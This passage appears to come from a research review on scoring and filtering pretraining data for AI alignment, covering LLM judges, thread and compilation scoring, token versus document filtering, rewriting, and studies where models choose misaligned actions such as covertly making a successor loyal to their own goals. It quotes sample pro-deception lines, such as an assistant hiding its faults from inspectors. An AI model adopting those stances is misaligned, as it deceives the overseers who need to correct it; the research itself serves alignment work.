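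People write "you" more often in replies, so these errors depend on where a comment appears. The share of comments labelled toxic falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply in the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 in Haiku's. On a 5 per cent sample, Yue and Vance replaced "you" with third-person words and had Haiku label the comments again. This removed 67 per cent of the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's, so the word itself causes much of the error.

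Showing Haiku the parent comment made the problem worse, widening the gap among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. In a separate test without the parent, an instruction that addressing someone is not toxic in itself also widened the gap. Haiku apparently judges a toxic reply less harshly when the parent it sees is toxic than when it is civil. With the parent shown, it flagged 69 per cent of toxic replies to toxic comments and 73 per cent of toxic replies to civil ones. Without the parent, it flagged 68 and 65 per cent respectively.

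These results concern toxicity, and a rubric about AI honesty may not lead to the same errors. But rebuttals often address the person they rebut, so a judge that made these errors would lower the scores of comments that should raise a thread's score. A team can replace "you" in a sample of comments to see whether its alignment scores change.

In the 5 per cent sample, Haiku flagged 18.8 per cent of the comments that the crowd considered non-toxic. Up to 88 per cent of clean ten-comment threads would therefore fail a minimum rule, depending on how strongly the errors cluster.

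Including the parent comment seems to help when scoring some other properties. *VASTU* (2026) tests whether models can recognise the comments that a particular Reddit community values. Every prompted model improved most when given the parent together with the community's name and description. The name and description alone had mixed effects. The best prompted result was only 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, and small models trained for the task did better even without context. In *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (2025), by contrast, adding users' posting history, forum rules and article titles didn't significantly help GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model.

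Giving the judge the whole thread creates a different problem, because models often misread long discussions. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 complete online discussions with a median length of about 73,000 tokens. Eighteen models answered 43.9 per cent correctly on average, compared with 72.4 per cent for human readers. The models averaged 59.8 per cent on questions about a single comment's meaning, 50.7 per cent on how a reply relates to its parent, and 38.6 per cent on comparisons between branches. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, now has more capable successors, so the absolute scores are probably out of date.

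A further experiment with Opus 4.7 is more useful for designing a scoring scheme. On a subset of the questions, the model answered 63.1 per cent correctly when it reasoned step by step. Showing it the relevant part of the thread raised this to 66.7 per cent, giving it the correct label for each comment under the question's criterion raised it to 81.4 per cent, and doing both raised it to 98.6 per cent. The model could combine the evidence well enough once it had the correct labels.

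This favours scoring each comment with its parent in view and letting a program combine the scores, provided the team has checked that its judge handles the parent well. With an 800-token prompt, the judge reads 11,540 tokens to score the ten comments in the example this way, compared with 1,640 to score the thread in one call. For a thread this short, a team could reasonably ask for all ten scores in one call.

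### How corpus builders turn threads into documents

A judge can score a full thread only if the corpus contains it. Dolma compares three ways of turning 378 million Reddit posts and comments into documents. The table shows the hostile post and its nine rebuttals in each format.

| Format in Dolma's comparison | Documents in the example | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Every post and comment separate | ten | 1 for the post, 8 for each reply |
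| Comments joined into dialogues, opening post separate | two, if all replies go into one dialogue | 1 and 8 |
| Post and all comments together | one | 7.3, 5.5 or 1, depending on the rule |

The builders trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on each format. The models trained on separate posts and comments did better on their tests. The main results they show are for HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. They hypothesize that the artificial formatting needed to join comments hurts training, but they left further investigation to later work. The tests measured general ability, so they don't show which format leads to better conduct.

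*Dolma* also reports removing comments shorter than 500 characters and opening posts shorter than 400. At four characters per token, each rebuttal in the example has about 240 characters and the hostile post about 1,200, so these limits would delete all nine rebuttals and keep the post. Dolma's toxicity filter might still catch the insults, but it would probably miss a polite post with the same argument.

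### When the text no longer shows who is speaking

Web pages lose comments even earlier, when software extracts the text from the page code. The documentation of Trafilatura, an extraction tool, lists main text, metadata and comments as separate kinds of output, and its usage guide suggests turning off comments, tables and fallback methods to shorten processing time. If a team turns off comments when extracting a hostile blog post whose comments rebut it, only the post remains, and every aggregation rule gives the document a 1.

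Extraction can also remove speakers' names from the comments it keeps. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to extract the main article, post or discussion and leave out comments, author names and date stamps. On a forum page, the model has to infer which comments belong to the discussion, and even if it keeps them all, the extracted text will lack the speakers' names.

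Without names and reply links, a judge can't always tell who in a comment thread is defending deception. Suppose one user writes that an assistant should keep its faults to itself, another asks, "Even from the inspectors?", and the next line is "Especially from them." If the first user wrote that line, one person is defending deception and another is questioning it. If a third user wrote it, two people are defending deception. The second user could also be answering their own question sarcastically.

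Restoring the thread structure afterwards is unreliable. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) reports that models had difficulty matching human labels of which remarks in a transcript belonged to the same thread, and that adding example transcripts helped most of them only slightly. The transcripts recorded live talk, where conversations can overlap. In the *LongSocialBench* test, shuffling the comments lowered accuracy from 43.9 to 40.4 per cent. The drop is small partly because the discussions helped the models so little, as they scored 38.0 per cent from the question alone.

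The choice of extractor can change a page's alignment score before any judge reads it. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Extractor* that the set of pages passing the same filters differs substantially between extractors. Combining the results of several extractors increased the number of tokens by up to 71 per cent without lowering benchmark performance. The researchers didn't measure what happened to comment threads.

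*ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces extraction rules with a small language model trained to mark the lines of a page that aren't main content, then keep, edit, delete or rewrite what is left. Keeping, editing and deleting never add words, so a speaker's name stays unless the model removes it. Rewriting replaces the whole page with new text, which could turn an argument among ten people into a summary in a single voice.

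A team that extracts its own text can store an ID for each comment, the ID of its parent comment and a pseudonym for its author. The judge's copy can then label each comment, for example "User 4, replying to User 1", even if the training copy doesn't. But without those labels, the model will be trained without the information about who is speaking that the judge had when scoring.

### One norm or ten speech acts

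People also disagree about what a thread is. On one view, a thread teaches a norm through its replies. The hostile post and its rebuttals together show that people reject deceiving inspectors, so the thread should be scored as a whole, and possibly highly. On the other view, each comment is a separate speech act, such as an insult or an objection. An insult is still an insult when nine replies object to it, and a model trained on the thread can learn to write both insults and objections.

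Both views allow the judge to see the parent. They differ on whether a good reply should improve the score of the text it answers. They also predict different results if someone trains models on altered versions of many such threads and then tests how those models behave:

| Comparison | If the thread teaches a norm | If each comment acts separately |
|---|---|---|
| All ten comments in one document, or in ten | one document leads to more honest conduct | little difference |
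| Rebuttals below the post they answer, or moved below unrelated posts | the original order works better | little difference |
| Hostile post kept with its rebuttals, or deleted | deleting it weakens the lesson | deleting it improves conduct |

Dolma's comparison of thread formats resembles the first row, but it tests plausible continuations, so it can't show whether a model has learned to side with the hostile post or with the people who objected to it.

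## How should a compilation with conflicting parts be scored?

Unlike the comments in a thread, which respond to one another, the texts in a compilation were written separately, so the document may have no overall stance for a judge to score. Compilations include anthologies, newsletters, quotation lists, link round-ups, collected letters and scanned periodicals.

*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from running an existing toxicity classifier on historical texts. One passage with an extremely high score contained advice on discipline at work, an advertisement for baking powder and a notice about the coming census. The classifier received these items as one text, although a newspaper reader would never have connected them. The paper attributes the score to a few harmless words, "fear, hate and strike" in the advice and "army" in the notice. *Common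 Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar difficulty with copyright, since each article on a blog's home page may carry a different licence.

| Compilation | What its parts share | Signs of a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthology | an editor and usually a theme | a title with an author's name |
| Newsletter | a writer or publisher | a heading |
| Quotation list | a compiler's reason for choosing them | the name after each quotation |
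| Link round-up | a compiler's interests | a new link |
| Collected letters | at least one correspondent | a date, greeting or signature |
| Scanned periodical | a publisher and a date | a headline or a new column |

The title of a quotation list can matter more than any of the quotations. A list that includes "An honest machine is a useless machine" endorses the claim if it is titled "Wise words on technology" but rejects it if it is titled "Famous bad advice". A link round-up doesn't contain the articles it links to, and a link isn't necessarily a recommendation.

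A team can score a compilation in four steps:

1. Find the boundaries between the parts.
2. Score each part in a separate call, with its title and author's name in view.
3. Measure how far apart the scores are.
4. Split the document if the scores differ by more than the judge's own errors would explain, unless one part comments on another.

### Finding the boundaries

The best boundaries are those that somebody has already recorded. Libraries commonly store digitised newspapers with a METS file, which groups the text into articles and sections, according to *Towards Hierarchical Structure Understanding of Newspaper Images* (2026). A team that keeps only the plain text loses these boundaries and has to guess where they were.

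Headings are the next best guide. *Reading the unreadable* (2025) describes a program that divides nineteenth-century newspapers into articles. The article titles were mostly in capitals and in separate paragraphs, so the program starts a new article at each title and adds everything up to the next one. *From Show Programmes to Data* (2025) reports that 99.2 per cent of divisions were correct when checked by hand, for scans that show several pages of a theatre programme at once. Those pages usually have the same width, which helps the software. Both methods depend on such regular features and may do much worse on compilations that lack them.

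The *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) cuts each newspaper scan into pieces before it reads the text, then labels the type, subject and language of each piece. A judge could also score each piece for alignment at that point. But a piece isn't always a whole article, and an article that continues on a later page has to be rejoined before a judge can score it fairly.

When a document has no headings, software can look for changes of topic. TextTiling (1997), as summarised in *SegNSP* (2026), compares the vocabulary of neighbouring blocks of text and puts a boundary where it shifts. A language model can also find the boundaries. *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models* (2026) recommends numbering the sentences and asking the model for the numbers where new segments begin, because copying out the text with markers wastes tokens and can introduce errors. According to *Toward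 General Semantic Chunking* (2026), earlier studies found that prompted models such as ChatGPT did worse on long documents than models trained for the task, though newer models may have closed that gap. For badly scanned text, Langlais and colleagues trained a model called Segmentext to cope with broken layouts.

For alignment scoring, however, topic is an unreliable guide to where one part ends and another begins, and a change of author is more informative. Essays for and against deceptive machines use much the same vocabulary, so a topic method may miss the boundary between them. It may also split a single essay that covers several topics.

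Missing a boundary is usually worse than adding an extra one. If a 3,000-token essay that scores 8 is merged with a 1,000-token essay that scores 1, their token-weighted mean is 6.25, and the bad essay no longer stands out. An extra boundary inside a good essay just produces two good scores, and a program can rejoin neighbouring parts by the same author before anyone splits the document.

### Measuring the spread

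Consider an anthology with three essays and no introduction:

| Essay | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| On candour | 6,000 | 9 |
| On audits | 3,000 | 8 |
| In praise of a machine that fools its inspectors | 1,000 | 1 |

The token-weighted mean is (6,000 × 9 + 3,000 × 8 + 1,000 × 1) / 10,000 = 7.9. Removing the document would lose 9,000 good tokens, and keeping it would admit 1,000 bad ones. Splitting it into three documents lets the team keep two essays and drop the third. Scoring the essays separately takes 12,400 input tokens because the 800-token prompt is repeated for each essay, compared with 10,800 for scoring the anthology in one call.

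The simplest measure of spread is the range, the highest part score minus the lowest, which is 8 here. The token-weighted standard deviation also takes length into account:

√(0.6 × (9 − 7.9)² + 0.3 × (8 − 7.9)² + 0.1 × (1 − 7.9)²) = 2.3.

The range is better for finding short bad parts, while the weighted standard deviation is better for describing how divided a document is overall. For example, if a 10,000-token newsletter scores 8 throughout except for a 100-token item that scores 1, its range is 7 but its weighted standard deviation is only 0.7.

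Judge error alone also produces a spread in the parts' scores, and the spread widens as the number of parts grows. The next table assumes that every part deserves the same score and that the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier examples.

| Parts | Average range | Range that 5% of uniform documents exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
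| 20 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 6.1 |

A fixed rule that splits every document with a range above 3 would split about 9 per cent of uniform three-part documents and about half of uniform ten-part ones. The anthology's range of 8 is far above the 3.3 in the table, so chance is a poor explanation for it. With the missed boundary described above, the anthology's range would be 9 − 6.25 = 2.75, just below the threshold for two parts, so the team would leave the document whole.

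If the judge misreads a publication's house style and scores every part two points too low, the range of the scores stays the same. Shared errors therefore distort the range less than the mean. If the errors in any two parts' scores have correlation ρ, the team can multiply the thresholds by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.3 lowers the threshold for three parts from 3.3 to 2.8.

To estimate the size of the errors, a team can score a sample of parts twice, square the differences between the two scores, halve the average and take the square root. For example, differences of 1, −2, 0 and 1 give √(1.5 / 2) = 0.87. The second reading should use a reworded prompt or another judge, as when rescoring low passages.

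In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) had several LLM judges rate models' answers for alignment. Two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.95. If their errors were independent and equally large, error would account for 5 per cent of the variance in the scores, which is an error of about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of 3. But the judges rated answers to set questions, and many of the answers came from models that Epifano had trained on bad advice. Errors could easily be larger for long essays with less obvious faults.

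Even a real difference in scores may not justify splitting a compilation. Essays that score 9 and 5 are far enough apart to count as different, but a team that removes only text below 3 would keep both and has no reason to split them. If one part scores below the removal threshold, it is worth rescoring the highest and lowest parts before splitting.

### What splitting can lose

Suppose the anthology also has a 500-token introduction, which scores 9, where the editor explains that the essay on fooling inspectors is included as a warning and that its argument is wrong. The document's token-weighted mean rises only from 7.9 to 8.0, but splitting the anthology would now separate the essay from the only passage that rejects it, and someone reading the introduction couldn't see the essay the editor is criticizing.

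The rubric suggested earlier caps the score at 3 for a document that praises deception, unless "the author" rejects that praise. In an anthology, "the author" could mean the essayist who praises deception or the editor who rejects it, and the cap applies only under the first reading. A rubric for compilations should state whose rejection counts and how much of it is needed, since one disapproving sentence from an editor does little to offset 1,000 tokens of sustained advocacy.

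The team can keep the introduction and the bad essay together as one document of 1,500 tokens, with a token-weighted mean of 3.7. It can also copy the editor's comment to the start of the essay and split everything else. The judge can check whether any part comments on another by reading the introduction, the list of titles and the opening of each part. Collected letters need this check more than most compilations, since a writer may retract in one letter what they claimed in an earlier one.

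For the same reason, an essay that quotes a manifesto and then refutes it should stay whole, however large its spread.

### What the scorer should report

| Output | Result for the three essays | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 7.9 | any sign of the bad essay |
| Score with spread | 7.9, range 8 | which part is bad |
| List of part scores | 9, 8 and 1, with positions | whether the parts refer to each other |
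| "Mixed" label | mixed | how much of the text is bad |

If the lengths were reversed, with 6,000 tokens in the bad essay and 1,000 in the one on candour, the mean would fall to 3.9 but the label and the range would stay the same. The list of part scores is the best record to keep, because it takes only a few numbers per part and a program can calculate the other three outputs from it. The record should also include each part's original document ID and its position in that document, so that the team can undo a split.

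### Cutting the bad part

Removing, splitting, cutting, adding a notice and rewriting have different effects on the three essays:

| Action | Good tokens kept | Bad tokens kept | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the document | 0 | 0 | wastes two good essays |
| Split it and drop the bad essay | 9,000 | 0 | the good essays lose their shared setting |
| Cut the bad essay and keep the rest together | 9,000 | 0 | other parts may refer to the missing essay |
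| Add a notice | 9,000 | 1,000 | the essay itself is unchanged |
| Rewrite the bad essay | 9,000 | 0, if it works | the text no longer records what its writer thought |

Cutting has the most evidence, though most of it concerns web-page clutter. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to label every line in 20,000 documents from FineWeb, in batches of up to 15 consecutive lines so that each line usually had some context. After corrections, 86 per cent of the 328,472 lines counted as clean and 0.74 per cent as offensive or inappropriate. Most of the others contained things like formatting errors, references and advertising. Two people checked 726 lines, and their agreement with the model on which lines were clean averaged 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

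A small classifier then scored the lines of a 10-billion-token sample. Unlike GPT-4o mini, it was trained on single lines without their neighbours. *FinerWeb-10BT* reports training small GPT-2 models on the full sample and on versions with 8 and 25 per cent of the data cut. Models trained on either cut version reached the full sample's best score on HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, in about 32 per cent fewer training steps. Henriksson and colleagues didn't compare this with cutting lines at random, so it's unclear how much the choice of lines mattered.

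The result is encouraging for boilerplate, but it is weak evidence about cutting praise for deception. A copyright notice can be cut without affecting the rest of the page, but other sentences may depend on a claim in an argument. The offensive lines, the closest to an alignment category, were also the hardest for the classifier to distinguish from other text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise found that removing single tokens worked better than removing documents, but its target was medical knowledge.

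Cuts can leave a document in fragments. The pipeline for *Olmo 3* (2025) first removes lines and paragraphs with boilerplate or too many digits, then discards any document that these cuts have reduced to almost nothing. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a stricter safeguard for removing duplicated text, which groups neighbouring candidates for deletion and removes a group only if it is long enough. That rule is sensible for duplicates, but an alignment filter that used it would leave a single bad sentence in place. Cutting whole essays or newsletter items usually avoids leaving fragments, because their writers meant them to be read alone.

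### Adding a notice

Arnett and colleagues avoided removing everything offensive because they wanted to preserve historical texts, which are scarcer than web pages. Most of their material dates from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They had Llama 3.1 rate two million samples from 0 to 3 for violence and for each of four kinds of bias, based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability. They then trained a classifier, Celadon, on these ratings. Celadon labeled 100,000 samples in 5 minutes, compared with 205 minutes for Llama.

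The five ratings add up to a total, and the total determines the treatment:

- The text stays as it is if the total is at most 3 and no category scores 3.
- It gets a content warning if the total is 4 to 6, or if it is 3 and comes from a single category.
- With a total of 7 or more, it goes to a language model for closer scrutiny and possible rewriting.

This rule gives odd results for a newspaper page with unrelated items. Suppose one item scores 3 for race, a second scores 2 for gender and a third scores 2 for religion, with no other points. If the page is scored as one text, it totals 7 and is sent for possible rewriting. If the items are scored separately, the one about race gets a warning and the other two stay as they are.

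The model that writes the warning has to explain why the content may be harmful without being told which categories the classifier flagged. If it considers the text harmless, it can write that instead, which may correct a classifier error. Arnett and colleagues tested the classifier but didn't train models with and without the warnings, so the benefit of a warning is still an assumption.

In a long compilation, the notice should be next to the part it concerns. A notice at the top of the anthology would be 9,000 tokens away from the bad essay, and splitting the document later would separate them. The essay should also keep its own score of 1. Otherwise, a judge that reads the notice may raise the score even though the essay is unchanged.

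### Rewriting the bad part

*DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a small model reads each chunk of a document, up to 1,024 tokens long, and decides whether to drop it, leave it unchanged or clean it. Cleaning can mean deleting lines, repairing the text or rewriting it to add explanations, and the model writes specific instructions for each rewrite. A program then rejoins the chunks in their original order.

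The small model either dropped or left unchanged about 35 per cent of the chunks. The table shows average scores on 11 general benchmarks for models that Huang and colleagues trained on the resulting data.

| Training data | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 37.6 | 44.8 |
| Everything rewritten, RePro method | 37.8 | 43.3 |
| Everything rewritten, ReWire method | 38.3 | 45.0 |
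| Treatment chosen for each chunk | 40.0 | 47.7 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on rewritten text reduces the variety of the language, which is a reason to leave the good essays in the anthology untouched. But their system assesses text quality, and it handles each chunk separately, so it would not account for an editor's warning in another chunk.

*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) raises two problems: a narrow edit can remove the offensive words but leave the offensive idea, and a freer rewrite may distort the writer's stance. Without its insults, the sentence "Only a fool builds an assistant that tells those idiots in inspection the truth" becomes "Nobody should build an assistant that tells inspectors the truth", which is more polite but still deserves a 1.

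Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a language model rewrite hateful statements and kept the versions that best combined low toxicity with closeness to the original meaning. After GPT2-XL was trained on these rewrites, the probability that it produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 0.42 to 0.18. The same selection method would suit the essay on fooling inspectors poorly, because the essay is bad due to its meaning, which a faithful rewrite would preserve.

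Epifano compared deleting bad training examples with correcting them. He trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary chat examples. Such training can also make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Epifano then deleted a fixed quarter or half of the bad answers, or had another model replace them with correct ones, and measured the share of coherent answers that a judge rated misaligned.

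| Share of bad answers treated | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| A quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| Half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Rewording alone didn't help. When Epifano had a tenth of the bad answers paraphrased with their bad advice intact, the rate was 29.6 per cent, too close to 28.5 to show a difference with only three training runs. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding correct answers to new medical questions gave a rate of 23.1 per cent, so some of the benefit probably came from having more good advice in the data.

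The comparison slightly favours correction, because every model trained for the same number of steps. After a quarter of the examples were deleted, the rest came up more often, so bad answers still appeared about 5,900 times in training, compared with about 5,100 after correction. The comparison also tested only short answers to known questions. An essay has no single correct version, and whoever rewrites it to oppose deception is writing a new essay. A team that does this should label the result as a rewrite, remove the original writer's name and have a different judge score it. A keyword count is not an adequate check. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that harmful terms became much rarer in rephrased web text but didn't disappear, since a text that explains why something is harmful usually has to name it.

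## Which unit best matches what a model learns from a document?

If an alignment score is supposed to predict what a language model will learn from a text, the scoring unit should reflect how the model is trained on that text. The model learns from one token at a time, using only the earlier text, and a long document is often split into several pieces. A judge, by contrast, can read the whole document before scoring any part of it. For factual knowledge, the best evidence supports units far smaller than a document. The right unit for values is less certain, because the main training experiment on alignment added or removed whole documents.

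### Training sequences

Training software feeds text to a model in sequences of limited length. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. For a sequence of tokens x₁ to x_T, the software minimises the loss

−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)].

Each token adds one term to the training loss. On Page A, the passage that scores 1 contributes 400 of the 4,000 terms, the same share it has in a token-weighted mean. In that mean, the nine sound passages offset the bad one, but learning to predict them doesn't directly undo what the model learns from predicting it.

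In the formula, each prediction also depends only on earlier text. If an author defends deception for a page and then rejects the argument, the model predicts the defence without the rejection in its context. Training on the rejection can only teach the model to predict a rejection after a defence of that kind.

Sequence length limits the context further. Tice and colleagues, who used the keyword filter described earlier, trained their models on 500 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048 tokens, then on another 50 billion in sequences of up to 16,384. About 91 per cent of the training text was therefore in the shorter sequences. If Page A starts at the beginning of a 2,048-token sequence, that sequence ends partway through the sixth passage. The model then learns the bad seventh passage with only the preceding 352 tokens of the page as context.

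A cut can also separate a claim from its disclaimer. If cuts fall at random, the chance of this is roughly the number of tokens from the start of the first to the end of the second, divided by the sequence length.

| Tokens covering both claim and disclaimer | Chance of separation, 2,048-token sequences | Chance of separation, 16,384-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 6% |
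| 5,000 | 100% | 31% |
| 10,500 | 100% | 64% |

The last row is the anthology from the previous section, where the editor uses the introduction to reject an essay that begins 9,000 tokens later. With 2,048-token sequences, the model never has the introduction in context when it trains on the essay. A judge that raises the essay's score because of the introduction counts a warning that can't affect the model's predictions of the essay's text.

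The judge can match training more closely by reading each passage with the text before it, up to the length of a training sequence. For a 20,000-token document with 400-token passages, 2,048-token sequences and an 800-token prompt, the judge reads about 138,000 tokens in total, compared with 60,000 for isolated passages. The rubric suggested earlier lifts its cap if the author rejects deception "anywhere in the text". That rule fairly describes the author's position, but it is too generous for predicting what a model learns.

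### Removing medical tokens or medical documents

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, is the most direct comparison of small and large units in training. One reason to expect a difference came from GPT-2, an early language model. It was trained on English documents but picked up basic French from the little French that some of them quoted.

Rathi and Radford tried to stop models from learning medicine while they learned everything else, including the neighbouring subject of biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, because models they could afford to train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and compared three filters:

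- Document filtering drops every document that a classifier considers medical.
- Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text but omits their terms from the loss. The model can use these tokens as context but gets no training in producing them.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so that the model doesn't see it at all.

The token filters needed a label for every token. Rathi and Radford produced these labels with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They picked out 600 medical features and labelled a token medical if at least two of them were unusually active on it. They also labelled neighbouring tokens medical if at least one of the features was active on them, so the label could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then trained a small classifier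 to reproduce the labels. It reads the text on both sides of a token because a word such as "virus" may concern medicine or computer security.

The fairest comparison used models with 521 million parameters, trained at a range of classifier thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. When the two kinds of filter made models equally worse at predicting medical text, filtering tokens did less harm to their prediction of biology text.

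They also expressed the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. Both slowdowns increased with model size.

Prediction loss may overstate how well token filters work, since masking acts directly on that loss. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on exam questions. Models trained with either kind of filter scored near chance on two sets of medical questions, so a 30-fold slowdown was already enough to bring scores that low. On open-ended health questions, however, token filtering reduced correct answers much more than document filtering did. The reduction is given as tenfold in the main text but as up to twentyfold in a caption.

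A likely reason for the gap is that medical sentences also occur in documents about other things. A document filter has to either keep such a sentence or discard the whole document, which is the same problem Page A poses for alignment.

### What wrong labels cost

Small units are useful only if their labels are reasonably accurate. Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels 11 per cent of the time. To test the effect of further errors, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped a share r of the classifier's labels, which raises the error rate to 0.11 + 0.78r. Flipping one label in ten therefore gives an error rate of about 19 per cent.

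When the classifier's error rate was low, a small increase made filtering significantly less effective, but once the rate was high, further errors had little effect. Lowering the classifier's threshold can make up for some of this. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, and a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In the experiments, though, the more aggressive filters also made models worse at non-medical subjects. An alignment team that filtered this aggressively would similarly lose discussions of honesty and oversight.

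Teams with a limited labelling budget may not need token-level labels. Rathi and Radford had a large model label whole sentences or whole documents, gave every token the label of its source text, and trained token classifiers on the result. Filters based on these classifiers were only slightly worse than those based on token labels, although the gap grew with model size. So a classifier can sometimes learn to score a smaller unit than the one that was labelled. This has not been shown for alignment, where it may be harder because a sentence about deception can count for or against alignment depending on its context, while a medical word is usually medical wherever it appears.

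### Whole documents can be enough for knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got strong results by filtering whole documents. They wanted to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon, and they measured this with exam questions on related but harmless knowledge. They flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a keyword list. The stricter version of the filter removed all flagged documents, or 8.42 per cent of the main training set's documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training.

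The resulting models had 6.9 billion parameters and performed about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training had failed with less than a tenth as much further training. The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge to answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage.

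O'Brien and colleagues didn't test units smaller than documents, and their models, subject and tests differ too much from Rathi and Radford's to compare the numbers. But O'Brien and colleagues' results show that documents can be a workable unit when most of the unwanted knowledge comes from specialist texts and the team can accept losing about a twelfth of its documents.

### From knowledge to values

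There is good reason to doubt that these findings apply to values. The sentence "Penicillin treats syphilis" teaches much the same fact in a novel as in a textbook. But "A good assistant keeps its faults to itself" may teach a model to admire concealment or to associate that view with villains, depending on who says it and what follows. Removing the sentence can prevent the model from learning the useful association as well as the harmful one.

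O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar line between knowledge and propensities, meaning tendencies such as being toxic or complying with harmful requests. They cite two projects, including *Safety Pretraining*, that filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models in both projects were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering didn't consistently help against further harmful training. They speculate that a filter can keep out precise knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents, while a propensity can emerge without any particular document. A model may also need some exposure to harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it.

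Token and document filtering also had different effects when Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. Token-filtered models refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and they didn't refuse ordinary questions notably more often. Document-filtered models refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models learned to distinguish words they had been trained on from words they hadn't. Praise for deception uses words that appear everywhere, so a filter can't separate the two groups of words as neatly.

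They nevertheless expect their results to extend to filtering for alignment, for example to stories about misaligned AI, but their experiments don't test this.

The closest token-level evidence on model behaviour comes from *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025). The method keeps toxic or copyrighted tokens in the context but avoids training the model to produce them. The model still learns to predict the harmless tokens that follow. The models became better at recognising toxic content without producing more of it.

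This approach suits quotation well. In the paragraph about the city's inquiry, a team could mask the quoted line about telling inspectors whatever keeps the project running and train on the inquiry's reply. The quotation would remain in the model's context, so the argument would stay intact. The team would need both the position of the quoted words and a judgement of the author's attitude. A whole-document score doesn't provide both, but a small scoring unit with a larger context unit does.

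In the medical experiments, removed knowledge was harder to restore than masked knowledge, probably because models can still learn something from masked tokens they see as context. That learning is a disadvantage if a model should stay ignorant of the material, but useful if it should recognise deception and argue against it.

### Adding good documents

To study alignment itself, Tice and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the amount and kind of text about AI in their training data. They gave each model questions in which an AI assistant had to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

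| Training data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the training tokens. Language models wrote them to match the situations in the article questions, so the results in the first column partly reflect training on similar situations. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so the drop from 40 to 6 per cent on those questions is better evidence that the lesson generalised.

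The advantage persisted after further training. Once all the models had been trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, Tice and colleagues tested them again, prompting them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action in 34 per cent of the article questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model with added good documents. The model with added bad documents also ended up better than the unfiltered one, which fits the idea that some exposure to bad behaviour makes later correction easier.

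The results imply that scoring may be more useful for finding good documents to repeat than for finding the last bad ones. Removing over 9 per cent of the original data lowered the misaligned share on the article questions by 14 points, while adding about 1 per cent in good documents lowered it by 36. When Tice and colleagues combined the filter with the good documents, the model did about as well as with the good documents alone.

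The study doesn't compare scoring units, because the filter and the additions both worked on whole documents, but it suggests a risk in scoring passages in isolation. The good documents described an AI choosing the aligned action and explained why it had avoided the alternative, so many of them presumably described deception or a grab for power. If a judge scored those descriptions without context and a team gave each document its lowest passage score, the team could discard the kind of document that helped most.

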